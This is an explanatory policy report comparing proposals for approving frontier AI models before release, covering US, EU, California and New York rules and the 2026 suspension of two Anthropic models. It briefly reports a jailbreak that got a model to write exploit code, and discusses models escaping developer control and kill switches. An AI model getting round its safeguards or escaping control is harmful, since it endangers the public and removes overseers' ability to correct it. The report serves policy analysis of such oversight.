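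The evidence gives less support to the idea that monitoring after release can replace testing before it. Grennan and Town found that European doctors had learned almost nothing about stents from ordinary use, because nobody was systematically recording which patients received which stents and what happened to those patients. They calculated that if doctors could learn as much from ordinary use as from a trial, longer trials before sale would be unnecessary and the total benefit would rise by up to 18 per cent.

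## Who wants which model for frontier AI, and why?

Almost every recent proposal for frontier AI would have outsiders test a company's models or review the company's own tests. The proposals differ mainly in who, if anyone, could then stop a release.

### Drug-style approval

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for drug-style approval in October 2026 on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. He said that satisfying the FDA takes "about $1 billion worth of work", according to Entrepreneur. That is close to some estimates of the full cost of a new drug, including failed candidates, but the trial that decides an application usually costs far less.

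*'We would have been better off never developing it'* in Tom's Guide quotes a fuller version that Hinton gave to The Guardian. Under his proposal, companies would have to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm. He said thalidomide had shown that releasing a product and suing its maker afterwards was the wrong approach. He doesn't expect the companies to hold back on their own, because he believes their leaders understand the risks but would rather have the money.

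Thalidomide is a fair example for supporters of approval to use, since the United States, which reviewed the drug before sale, had far fewer victims than the countries that let it onto the market. But thalidomide was a sedative with a few known uses, and doctors could recognise the injuries. To show that a general-purpose model does more good than harm, a company would have to weigh millions of hours saved by programmers against a small chance, which no trial can measure, that somebody uses the model to design a virus. Supporters of approval can reply that this uncertainty should count against the company, as it does for drugs.

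According to the Financial Express, Hinton is particularly concerned that AI will help researchers build better AI at an ever faster pace. Approval before release would also miss this danger, because that work takes place inside the companies before they release anything.

### Where approval fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make drug approval possible. The regulator can identify the product and the company. It knows how to measure the main risks and can see whether the company has run the tests. A company can't easily develop or sell a drug in secret, partly because doctors control prescriptions and insurers decide which treatments to pay for. Carpenter and Ezell found that frontier AI falls short on each condition.

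A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but other companies can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, which changes its risks. The regulator then has to decide when the model has become a new product. Evidence is also harder to combine, because a thousand incident reports about a model may concern many different versions of it, while thousands of patients take the same pill. A rejected model can still be dangerous because thieves could copy and run it, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused.

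The large developers are easy to identify, but another company often deploys their models. That company may add its own safeguards without knowing much about how the developer trained the model, and it may lack the staff to test the result.

Experts can't yet assign probabilities to many of the harms AI might cause, and there are probably some they haven't thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, with the financial stress tests from before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

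Enforcement is difficult even for drugs. By 2013, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised for a group of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nobody watches AI developers nearly as closely. Developers could also hide a model or move to a country with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risk the two greatest obstacles.

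They don't conclude that approval is impossible, and they suggest several ways the conditions could improve:

- Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the owners of data centres may notice a project its developer hasn't reported.
- The rising cost of training may leave only a few developers, which a regulator could watch more easily.
- Researchers may agree on standard tests, learn to study what happens inside a model, and collect reports of incidents.
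- Governments can learn from lighter rules first. The American drug law of 1906 let officials act against drugs already on sale but gave them no veto. Congress added review before sale in 1938, after pharmacology and statistics had advanced.
- Countries may converge on stricter rules. Europe long had weaker drug regulation than the United States and then moved towards the American approach.

The last two points are hopeful, but they depend on a slow process, and drug regulation took most of a century to develop. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning may be a poor plan if society can't easily recover from an early failure. Someone who shares Hinton's fears would see that as a reason to start with strict rules.

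### Aviation-style certification

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* for regulation modelled on agencies such as the FAA. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety tests. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and his main evidence is the threat to cybersecurity from Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models.

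Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wants mandatory testing by a qualified outside body, and he wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release. Cars are an odd comparison here, because American carmakers don't need approval before they sell. If models later become more like nuclear materials, he would accept stricter rules. In the same essay, he asks the FDA to prepare faster approval routes for medicines developed with AI, because he expects more of them to work.

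Anthropic (2026) turned these ideas into its Advanced AI Framework. It would cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also pass one of two financial thresholds: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or an AI research and development budget above $1 billion a year. These companies would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the company's most capable models and publish its own assessment.

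Anthropic leaves open how an agency would stop a dangerous model. The agency could fine the company, forbid further releases until the company corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Legislators could let the agency do this directly or require it to go to court. They could also let it act only on a short list of violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, so that officials could not block a model on their judgment alone.

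The framework is therefore less like the FAA than Amodei's comparison suggests. Unlike an aircraft maker, an AI company could release its product without anyone's approval, and the agency would act only after it found a violation. The framework is closer to American car regulation, with mandatory outside testing added.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could stop a model only if it foresaw an imminent danger that the model would cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill's list does not include the framework's fourth risk,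 automated research.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that even then, only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the bill's thresholds were too high and that its list left out harms such as AI-powered fraud. Safety advocates were angrier about the procedure. One of them, Nathan Calvin, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, pointed out that Commerce would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. The bill would also override some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*,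 argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading developers have recently disclosed did damage on this scale. But the bill's test is the risk of future harm, so a minor incident could justify a suspension if it revealed a much larger danger. The word "imminent" may be the bigger obstacle to a suspension, because a judge would need evidence that a catastrophe was close.

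Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had taken the thresholds from California law and that courts should guard against abuse of such a strong power. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a statement in which he agreed that the bar must not be "so high that the power never gets used". He also pointed out that a court could halt a model that a company uses only internally. By 20 October Anthropic had promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

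Anthropic has its own reasons to fear a government that can act without a judge's approval. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft weaker than a rival House bill, but he thought weaker emergency powers made some sense for people who don't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

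Amodei went further on 30 November. Under his new outline, government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and training as well as use could be blocked, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). States could pass stricter rules than the federal ones. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait.

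The outline addresses several of the October complaints, but some legislators want a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

### Would certification protect large companies?

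Critics of licensing and certification often argue that such rules favour large companies, because start-ups can't afford the tests and reports. Medical devices provide some evidence for this. When the FDA moved some types of device to a less strictly regulated class, the companies with the least experience of dealing with the agency gained the most.

Anthropic's framework addresses the charge with thresholds. A start-up that earns $20 million a year from AI and spends $100 million on research would have no duties, however large its model. This exemption is weak because a small company may one day be able to build a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic acknowledges that the necessary compute may fall and suggests a threshold based on capability. But that would solve the problem only if it applied regardless of a company's revenue, and then some start-ups would have to pay for the tests.

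Carpenter and Ezell write that approval may work best in an industry with a few large companies, because a regulator can keep track of them. If so, the concentration that critics fear would make the regime easier to enforce.

### A supervised standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a government-supervised standards body in July 2026. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, and the body would have up to 30 days to review a model before release. A body like FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers, is attractive because it can draw on the industry's money and expertise while a government agency keeps the final say. The review would also be faster than the FDA's review of a drug, which takes 6 to 10 months.

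The main objection to a voluntary scheme is that a company can leave when it becomes inconvenient. According to InfoCom, Amodei argues that the public is at risk if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments. Brokers can't leave FINRA so freely. A defender of Hassabis's plan could answer that the voluntary period lets reviewers learn how to test models before the law depends on their judgment. Carpenter and Ezell describe a similar development in drug regulation.

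If the reviewers miss the 30-day deadline and the company may then go ahead, the scheme would also repeat the 1938 drug law's flaw of automatic approval.

### Outside evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's position has changed since 2023, when Sam Altman asked for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences. In June 2026 the company proposed outside evaluation without a veto over releases, and in September it called for mandatory national rules.

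In October, OpenAI and Anthropic sent proposals to California's governor, who had ordered state agencies to recommend further safety measures. The Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) compares the two proposals. OpenAI wants independent auditors to check every year whether a company has followed its published rules and the law. Separate technical reviewers would examine the evidence of a model's safety when serious risks arise in training, testing or internal use. Developers would have to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat appears.

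OpenAI's argument for this approach is that no single switch works for every system. A company may need to stop training, isolate an agent, cut off its access to a network or suspend a whole service. OpenAI would therefore divide the duty among developers, computing providers and the businesses that use the models, according to what each controls. It also warns that a developer can't always shut down copies of a model whose weights it has published.

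OpenAI has thus accepted a legal duty to stop dangerous systems, but it has not proposed that a regulator approve each release. The duty may not work if a developer fails to recognise a danger or doesn't want to act on it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says independent overseers should also examine cases where a developer did nothing.

Anthropic's letter addressed this problem by asking California to let its attorney general seek a court order temporarily suspending a model if an independent review had confirmed a catastrophic risk. The letter was dated 15 October, one day before Politico reported on the federal draft. Calvin read that draft as an attempt to stop states from using such powers. Cimino later said Anthropic would make it clearer that states keep a role in regulating whether a company can shut down its models.

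### No gate, or a gate with published rules

Opponents of approval also claim to be protecting the public, as in the essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. A model that finds security holes can help a hospital fix its computers or help a criminal break into them, so delaying its release can also make people less safe.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that licensing is neither feasible nor effective. It depends on keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands, which becomes harder as training gets cheaper and more people learn how to do it. They also worry that licences would leave a few companies supplying everyone, so that one flaw could affect thousands of products. They would rather strengthen society's defences. For example, when someone asks a model for a persuasive email, there is often no way to tell from the request whether the user is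 a salesman or a fraudster, but an email provider can block messages that link to a known fraudulent site.

Anthropic agrees that defences are necessary, and half of its framework concerns them, but it replies that disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure take years to build. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument about ordinary fraud, where defenders can learn from each attack. Their case is weaker for a biological weapon, because the first successful attack could kill a great many people.

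Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, objects to an approval requirement without published criteria. A company that doesn't know what it must show can't prepare for the review, and officials can treat friends and critics differently. The forced suspension of Anthropic's models in June shows why published criteria matter. Thezvi supports a power to halt models first and argue afterwards, but he calls that suspension "terrible" and "ad hoc" and wants a formal procedure that companies can quickly challenge in court. Aircraft makers have less to fear from arbitrary decisions because they can read most of the FAA's requirements before they start work. A regulator would have to know what to require before it could give AI companies the same certainty.

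### The proposals on the five questions

Only Hinton's proposal would clearly keep a model off the market if the regulator did nothing. Amodei's outline of 30 November would strengthen the two Anthropic documents in the table, but it is not yet a bill.

| Proposal | Who writes the requirement? | What evidence does the maker owe? | Who examines it? | What if the regulator says nothing? | What can the regulator do after release? |
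|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's drug-style approval | Not specified | Statistical evidence that the model does more good than harm | An independent authority | No release | Not specified |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Legislators, with an agency that reviews the criteria | Tests for four risks and regular public reports | The company and an independent evaluator | The release goes ahead | Fines, a ban on further releases or limits on use, perhaps only through a court |
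| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Congress | Tests, safety plans and public reports | Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce | The release goes ahead | Ask a judge to halt the model if there is an imminent risk of catastrophe |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, under government supervision | The model itself, for up to 30 days of review | The body | The release can go ahead while the scheme is voluntary | Little while the scheme is voluntary |
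| OpenAI's proposals | Legislators, with common standards for evaluation | Evidence of safety and of compliance with its own published rules | Independent auditors and technical reviewers | The release goes ahead | Enforce the developer's duty to use its shutdown mechanisms |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative to licensing | No licensing rule | None as a condition of a licence | No licensing authority | The release goes ahead | Strengthen defences against misuse |

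## What do governments require before a model is released?

In early December 2026, no US or EU law required developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model. The EU required developers to manage certain risks, California required them to publish information, and six large American companies had made voluntary promises to the White House. Yet in June the US government took one model off the market using an export law and held back another through a request.

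| Measure | Kind | What it asks of the developer before release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary promise | Up to 30 days of government access, if the developer agrees | Framework finished in August, contents secret |
| US export controls on two Anthropic models | Gate | A licence to serve any foreign user | Imposed on 12 June, withdrawn on 30 June |
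| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Internal controls and an outside auditor | First deadlines on 31 December |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure duty | A published safety framework and a report on the model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure duty | A published safety framework | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Standard, with disclosure duties | Tests, measures against the risks, and notice to the European Commission | In force; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |

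### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of President Trump's National Economic Council, said AI models should be proven safe "just like an FDA drug". The White House was then studying an executive order on security reviews before release, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had alarmed senior officials.

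The leaked draft order was much weaker than Hassett's comparison suggested. It would have given the government access to the most capable models 90 days before launch, but only if the companies agreed. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed the ceremony that day, saying that the order "could have been a blocker". According to press reports cited in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had each spoken to him since the previous evening. Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired his council on science and technology, worried that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory.

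On 2 June, Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which cuts the period of access to "up to 30 days". A developer that takes part first asks whether the model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this with a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model counts, the developer can let officials examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners may get the model well before the public does.

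The order does not require models to achieve any particular result, and it gives officials no new power to block a release. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

Nothing in the order's section on frontier models may be read "to authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't use the order as the legal basis for a licence, but this wording is narrower than the ban on licensing that Sacks has described. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

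### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

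Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and about a day of hurried discussions followed, according to Rasser. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

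In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It said that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps of this kind, so applying the same standard to all of them would halt nearly all new releases. It wanted any government power to block models set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

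Anthropic later tried to reproduce Amazon's results on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, with a lot of money at stake, and the government has not published its evidence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also mentions an alleged link to China, though the role this played in the decision remains unclear.

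On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models and their safeguards, and to supply staff and computing power for testing.

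The legal basis for the suspension was doubtful. Export law covers technology that leaves the country or that a foreigner receives inside it. But Rasser, citing an analysis in the Harvard Law Review, notes that when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server, the model's software stays on that server. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no existing law allowed the directive and that Congress must clearly authorise a decision of such importance. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later.

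The suspension was much like grounding an aircraft because it removed a product already in use. The FAA let the 737 MAX fly for more than four months after the first crash, while the Commerce Department acted within days of Fable's release and before anyone had reported serious harm. Acting quickly is valuable if the danger is real, but it isn't clear whether any independent body had checked Amazon's claim. The shutdown also hurt defenders. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

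Rasser wants Congress to create a body that can evaluate such claims and a legal power to act on its findings. For an acute threat, the body would have 72 hours to complete an emergency review and could then order temporary measures. The order would lapse unless independent experts validated the finding and the body issued a written decision within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, unlike in drug approval, where the company bears it.

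### GPT-5.6 and the unwritten licence

Two White House offices asked OpenAI in June to limit the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

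OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI described this more mildly, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The company accepted the limits, which lasted about two weeks, as the quickest route to a general release, and said they should not become "the long-term default".

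When Trump signed the June order, former White House adviser Dean Ball argued that its voluntary scheme was really a compulsory licence. In his Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done*, which carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views, he wrote that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. He added that even the administration didn't know what a company had to do to get permission. He thought the delays were expensive because developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up.

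The handling of GPT-5.6 supports Ball's view. OpenAI calls its decision voluntary, but it had good reason to treat a request as an order, because it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best model. Anthropic's experience also suggested that refusing a request was risky. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable from the market voluntarily.

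Ball is less convincing when he attributes all this to the executive order. The Commerce Department relied on export law, which it could have used without the order, and officials had not finished the voluntary framework when OpenAI limited its release. Anthropic had released Fable a week after the order without a formal decision from anyone, which would be impossible under a real licence. Ball expected the government to refuse every general release until it had a safety standard, but both models were widely available by mid-July.

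In practice, the government had an informal veto over the most capable models that summer, without the published criteria and right of appeal that normally come with a licence.

### A secret framework and a public accord

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents or say when companies would start using it. The June order classifies the test of cyber capabilities and the threshold for covered models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order does not classify the framework itself. An official replied that the White House had no duty to "broadcast" everything unclassified. Forlini (2026) reported the next day that only companies that might take part would learn the details.

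Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them, but the government can still publish the rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that encryption export rules long stated the key lengths that made a product subject to controls, while officials kept their methods classified. She wants the government to publish the criteria for covering a model, who gets early access and how a developer can appeal.

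De Mooy also wants a fixed deadline, after which the developer may release the model. This would work like the automatic approval that Congress abolished for drugs in 1962, except that the government could extend a restriction if it named its legal authority and gave its reasons. Whether that is enough depends on how many skilled reviewers the government has. Ball wrote in June that staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the crisis.

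On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to form internal teams to monitor what their models can do, work with outside auditors and create an independent committee to supervise the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). None of these promises gives the government a say over a release, and Trump said the accord was only morally binding.

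The accord now has deadlines. Officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committees meet by then. The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. However, the law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such promises can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. An injured person might then cite the accord in a lawsuit.

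### Bills in Congress after the elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, but Trump can veto any bill until January 2029. They will hold 56 Senate seats, so they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). They would therefore need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives, based on the count of 259 House Democrats in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

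None of the main proposals had become law by early December. Bills that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass lapse in early January, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

- The FRONTIER Act would create a federal system of oversight for frontier developers. It has support in both parties, which gives it a better chance than most in the Senate.
- The AI Safety Board bill would provide for 45 days of access to a model, half as long again as the June order allows. It faces the same possible veto.
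- The Senate draft reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, comes closest to a gate. It combines a legal duty of care with a government power to block models, but it would also override state AI laws, which the new majorities are unlikely to accept.
- The AI Kill Switch Act concerns shutting down dangerous systems, so it is a standard for control after training and does not require approval of a release. It also has support in both parties, and Wiblin sees signs that kill switches could attract enough votes to survive a veto.
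- Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, as banks do. This would be a gate for the company and not for each model, and Democrats disagree about whether to adopt it.

Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that hearings and demands for documents will come first, and says many of the proposals may not pass before the 2028 elections. It predicts that state laws will keep setting the minimum companies must meet.

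### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

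California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can break the law by lying about a risk or ignoring its own framework, but not by releasing a model that it has honestly described as dangerous, unless its framework rules that out.

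New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been a binding safety standard, but developers would not have needed an official's approval to release a model. The governor and legislature later replaced that text with one much closer to California's.

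### Duties without approval in the European Union

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a tenth of California's. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk but not under SB 53. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the EU threshold or the developer learns that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends.

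The developer must then evaluate the model, including with tests designed to provoke harmful behaviour. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties amount to a very general standard, because the Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in some of the detail while formal European standards are still missing. Developers that follow it write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they release it. Meta declined to sign the code, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

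The Commission receives all this information, but developers don't need its approval to release a model. They can go ahead if it doesn't respond to a notice or report. The EU doesn't even require a certificate from an outside body, which it does require for a pacemaker.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

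## What exactly would be approved, and at what stage?

A drug company asks the FDA to approve one molecule for one use, and an aircraft manufacturer asks the FAA to certify one design. It is less obvious what an AI company should submit, because a model and its uses can both change soon after a regulator tests the model.

### Why a model is hard to pin down

Suppose a regulator approves a language model in January. In February the developer retrains it slightly to shorten its answers, and keeps the name. In March a software firm fine-tunes it (trains it further on the firm's own data) to answer patients' questions for a clinic. In April a customer connects it to a web browser and a bank account. By May people are using it to write wills, a use that wasn't in the application. The January tests may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in any of these uses.

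Even small updates can change how well a model performs. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found in 2023 that accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 per cent in the March version of GPT-4 to 51 per cent in the June version, although OpenAI offered both as GPT-4.

A model can also become more capable without any change to its parameters. *Certified Safe* gives the example of "chain of thought", in which the user asks the model to reason in steps. When researchers described this technique, it immediately improved the results of all sufficiently capable models. Programmers can also build "scaffolding", software that runs the model in a more effective way. The simplest kind asks the same question many times and keeps the best answer. If a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of independent attempts, and the software can recognise a correct solution, the chance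 of solving it within 50 attempts is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent

A regulator who gave the model one attempt would probably conclude that it couldn't solve the problem.

### Five things a regulator could approve

| What the regulator approves | Risks it would catch | Risks it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Abilities that are dangerous in almost any use, such as help with biological weapons | Harms that depend on the use; abilities that later tools or training add; harm before release |
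| Each version | New dangers that an update introduces | Harms that depend on the use; harm before release |
| The product built on the model | Errors in a defined job, such as bad medical advice | Misuse by people who go to the general model directly; one flaw shared by many products |
| The company's safety process | Skipped tests, weak security and careless internal use | A dangerous model from a company that followed its procedures |
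| The training run | Poor protection against theft; dangerous abilities that appear during training | Abilities that nobody tests for; harms that depend on the use |

Requiring approval for each new version could keep people on a worse one. If a review took as long as the FDA's review of a drug, a company that updated its model monthly would always have six to ten versions waiting, and some of them would fix known flaws.

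Approving the company's safety process avoids that queue and can cover models the company never sells. However, the company can leave out an inconvenient danger, as American meat plants can in their hazard plans.

### Base models and applications

The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* reports the main conclusions of a discussion it convened among former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, who did not agree on everything. The FDA's method fits applications best, because a tester can check whether a product does a particular job safely and well. For a base model, the general model that other products build on, the regulator would have to identify all the possible harms in advance. The group called such problems "potentially intractable" and thought that financial regulators' work on risks to the whole system might be a better guide.

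Reviewing an application also shows who might suffer from its mistakes. For example, a landlord may buy software that screens tenants, but a tenant it wrongly rejects loses the flat. Someone who tests only the base model may never learn of this use.

The Ada Lovelace Institute nevertheless wants an approval gate for base models. It distinguishes the point where a risk begins from the point where it spreads. Racial bias, for instance, may begin in the training data, in the developer's choices or in a user's request, but it can spread to thousands of products once other companies build on the model. If regulators wait for those companies to find the problem, it may already be widespread. The institute therefore recommends different controls at each layer of the supply chain:

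- **Data and computing power.** Developers would notify the regulator of large training runs and document their data. A register of advanced chips could help officials find runs that nobody had reported.
- **The base model.** Developers would need approval before release, with audits by outside bodies and perhaps small trials under realistic conditions.
- **The application.** Existing agencies would approve risky uses. A company that wanted to use an approved model in a critical energy system would still need the energy regulator's consent, but the review would be easier because of the earlier approval.
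- **The host.** Cloud companies and sites that offer models for download would remove dangerous ones or report them.

The institute accepts that standard tests for base models don't exist yet. At first, it would base approval on disclosure and exploratory evidence, and make the requirements more precise as regulators learned. This approach would produce useful information, but officials would have little basis for refusing a model without a clear standard for passing.

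AI Now's experts are right that a regulator can't judge medical advice, tenant screening and share trading by testing one general model. But someone who asks that model for help with a virus isn't using an application that any agency has reviewed. It makes sense to test base models for the few abilities that are dangerous almost everywhere, and to review particular products for the other risks. Reviewers would still need information from the developer, so AI Now considers documentation of base models and their training data the minimum.

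### The checkpoints in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's procedure for new aircraft to base models. Other rules would cover products built on those models. A project would go through five stages, and a hypothetical federal agency would have to approve each move to the next stage.

1. **Planning.** The developer reports how much compute it intends to use. Models above 10²⁶ FLOP enter the process, and the agency can add a smaller one with an unusual design.
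2. **Before training.** The developer describes the model, its safety measures and the security of its data centres. It also predicts how well the model will perform at several points during training, with a margin of error. Training may begin only after the agency has checked all this.
3. **Training.** The developer tests partly trained versions against its predictions. Meanwhile, the agency writes the requirements for release, and the developer plans a test for each one.
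4. **Tests before release.** The developer runs the tests, and the agency repeats some of them without saying in advance which ones. If the model passes, the agency issues a "deployment card" that states where and how the developer may use it. Any other use is illegal.
5. **After release.** The developer reports incidents and tests the model again as new techniques appear. The agency can inspect the company and suspend or withdraw its approval.

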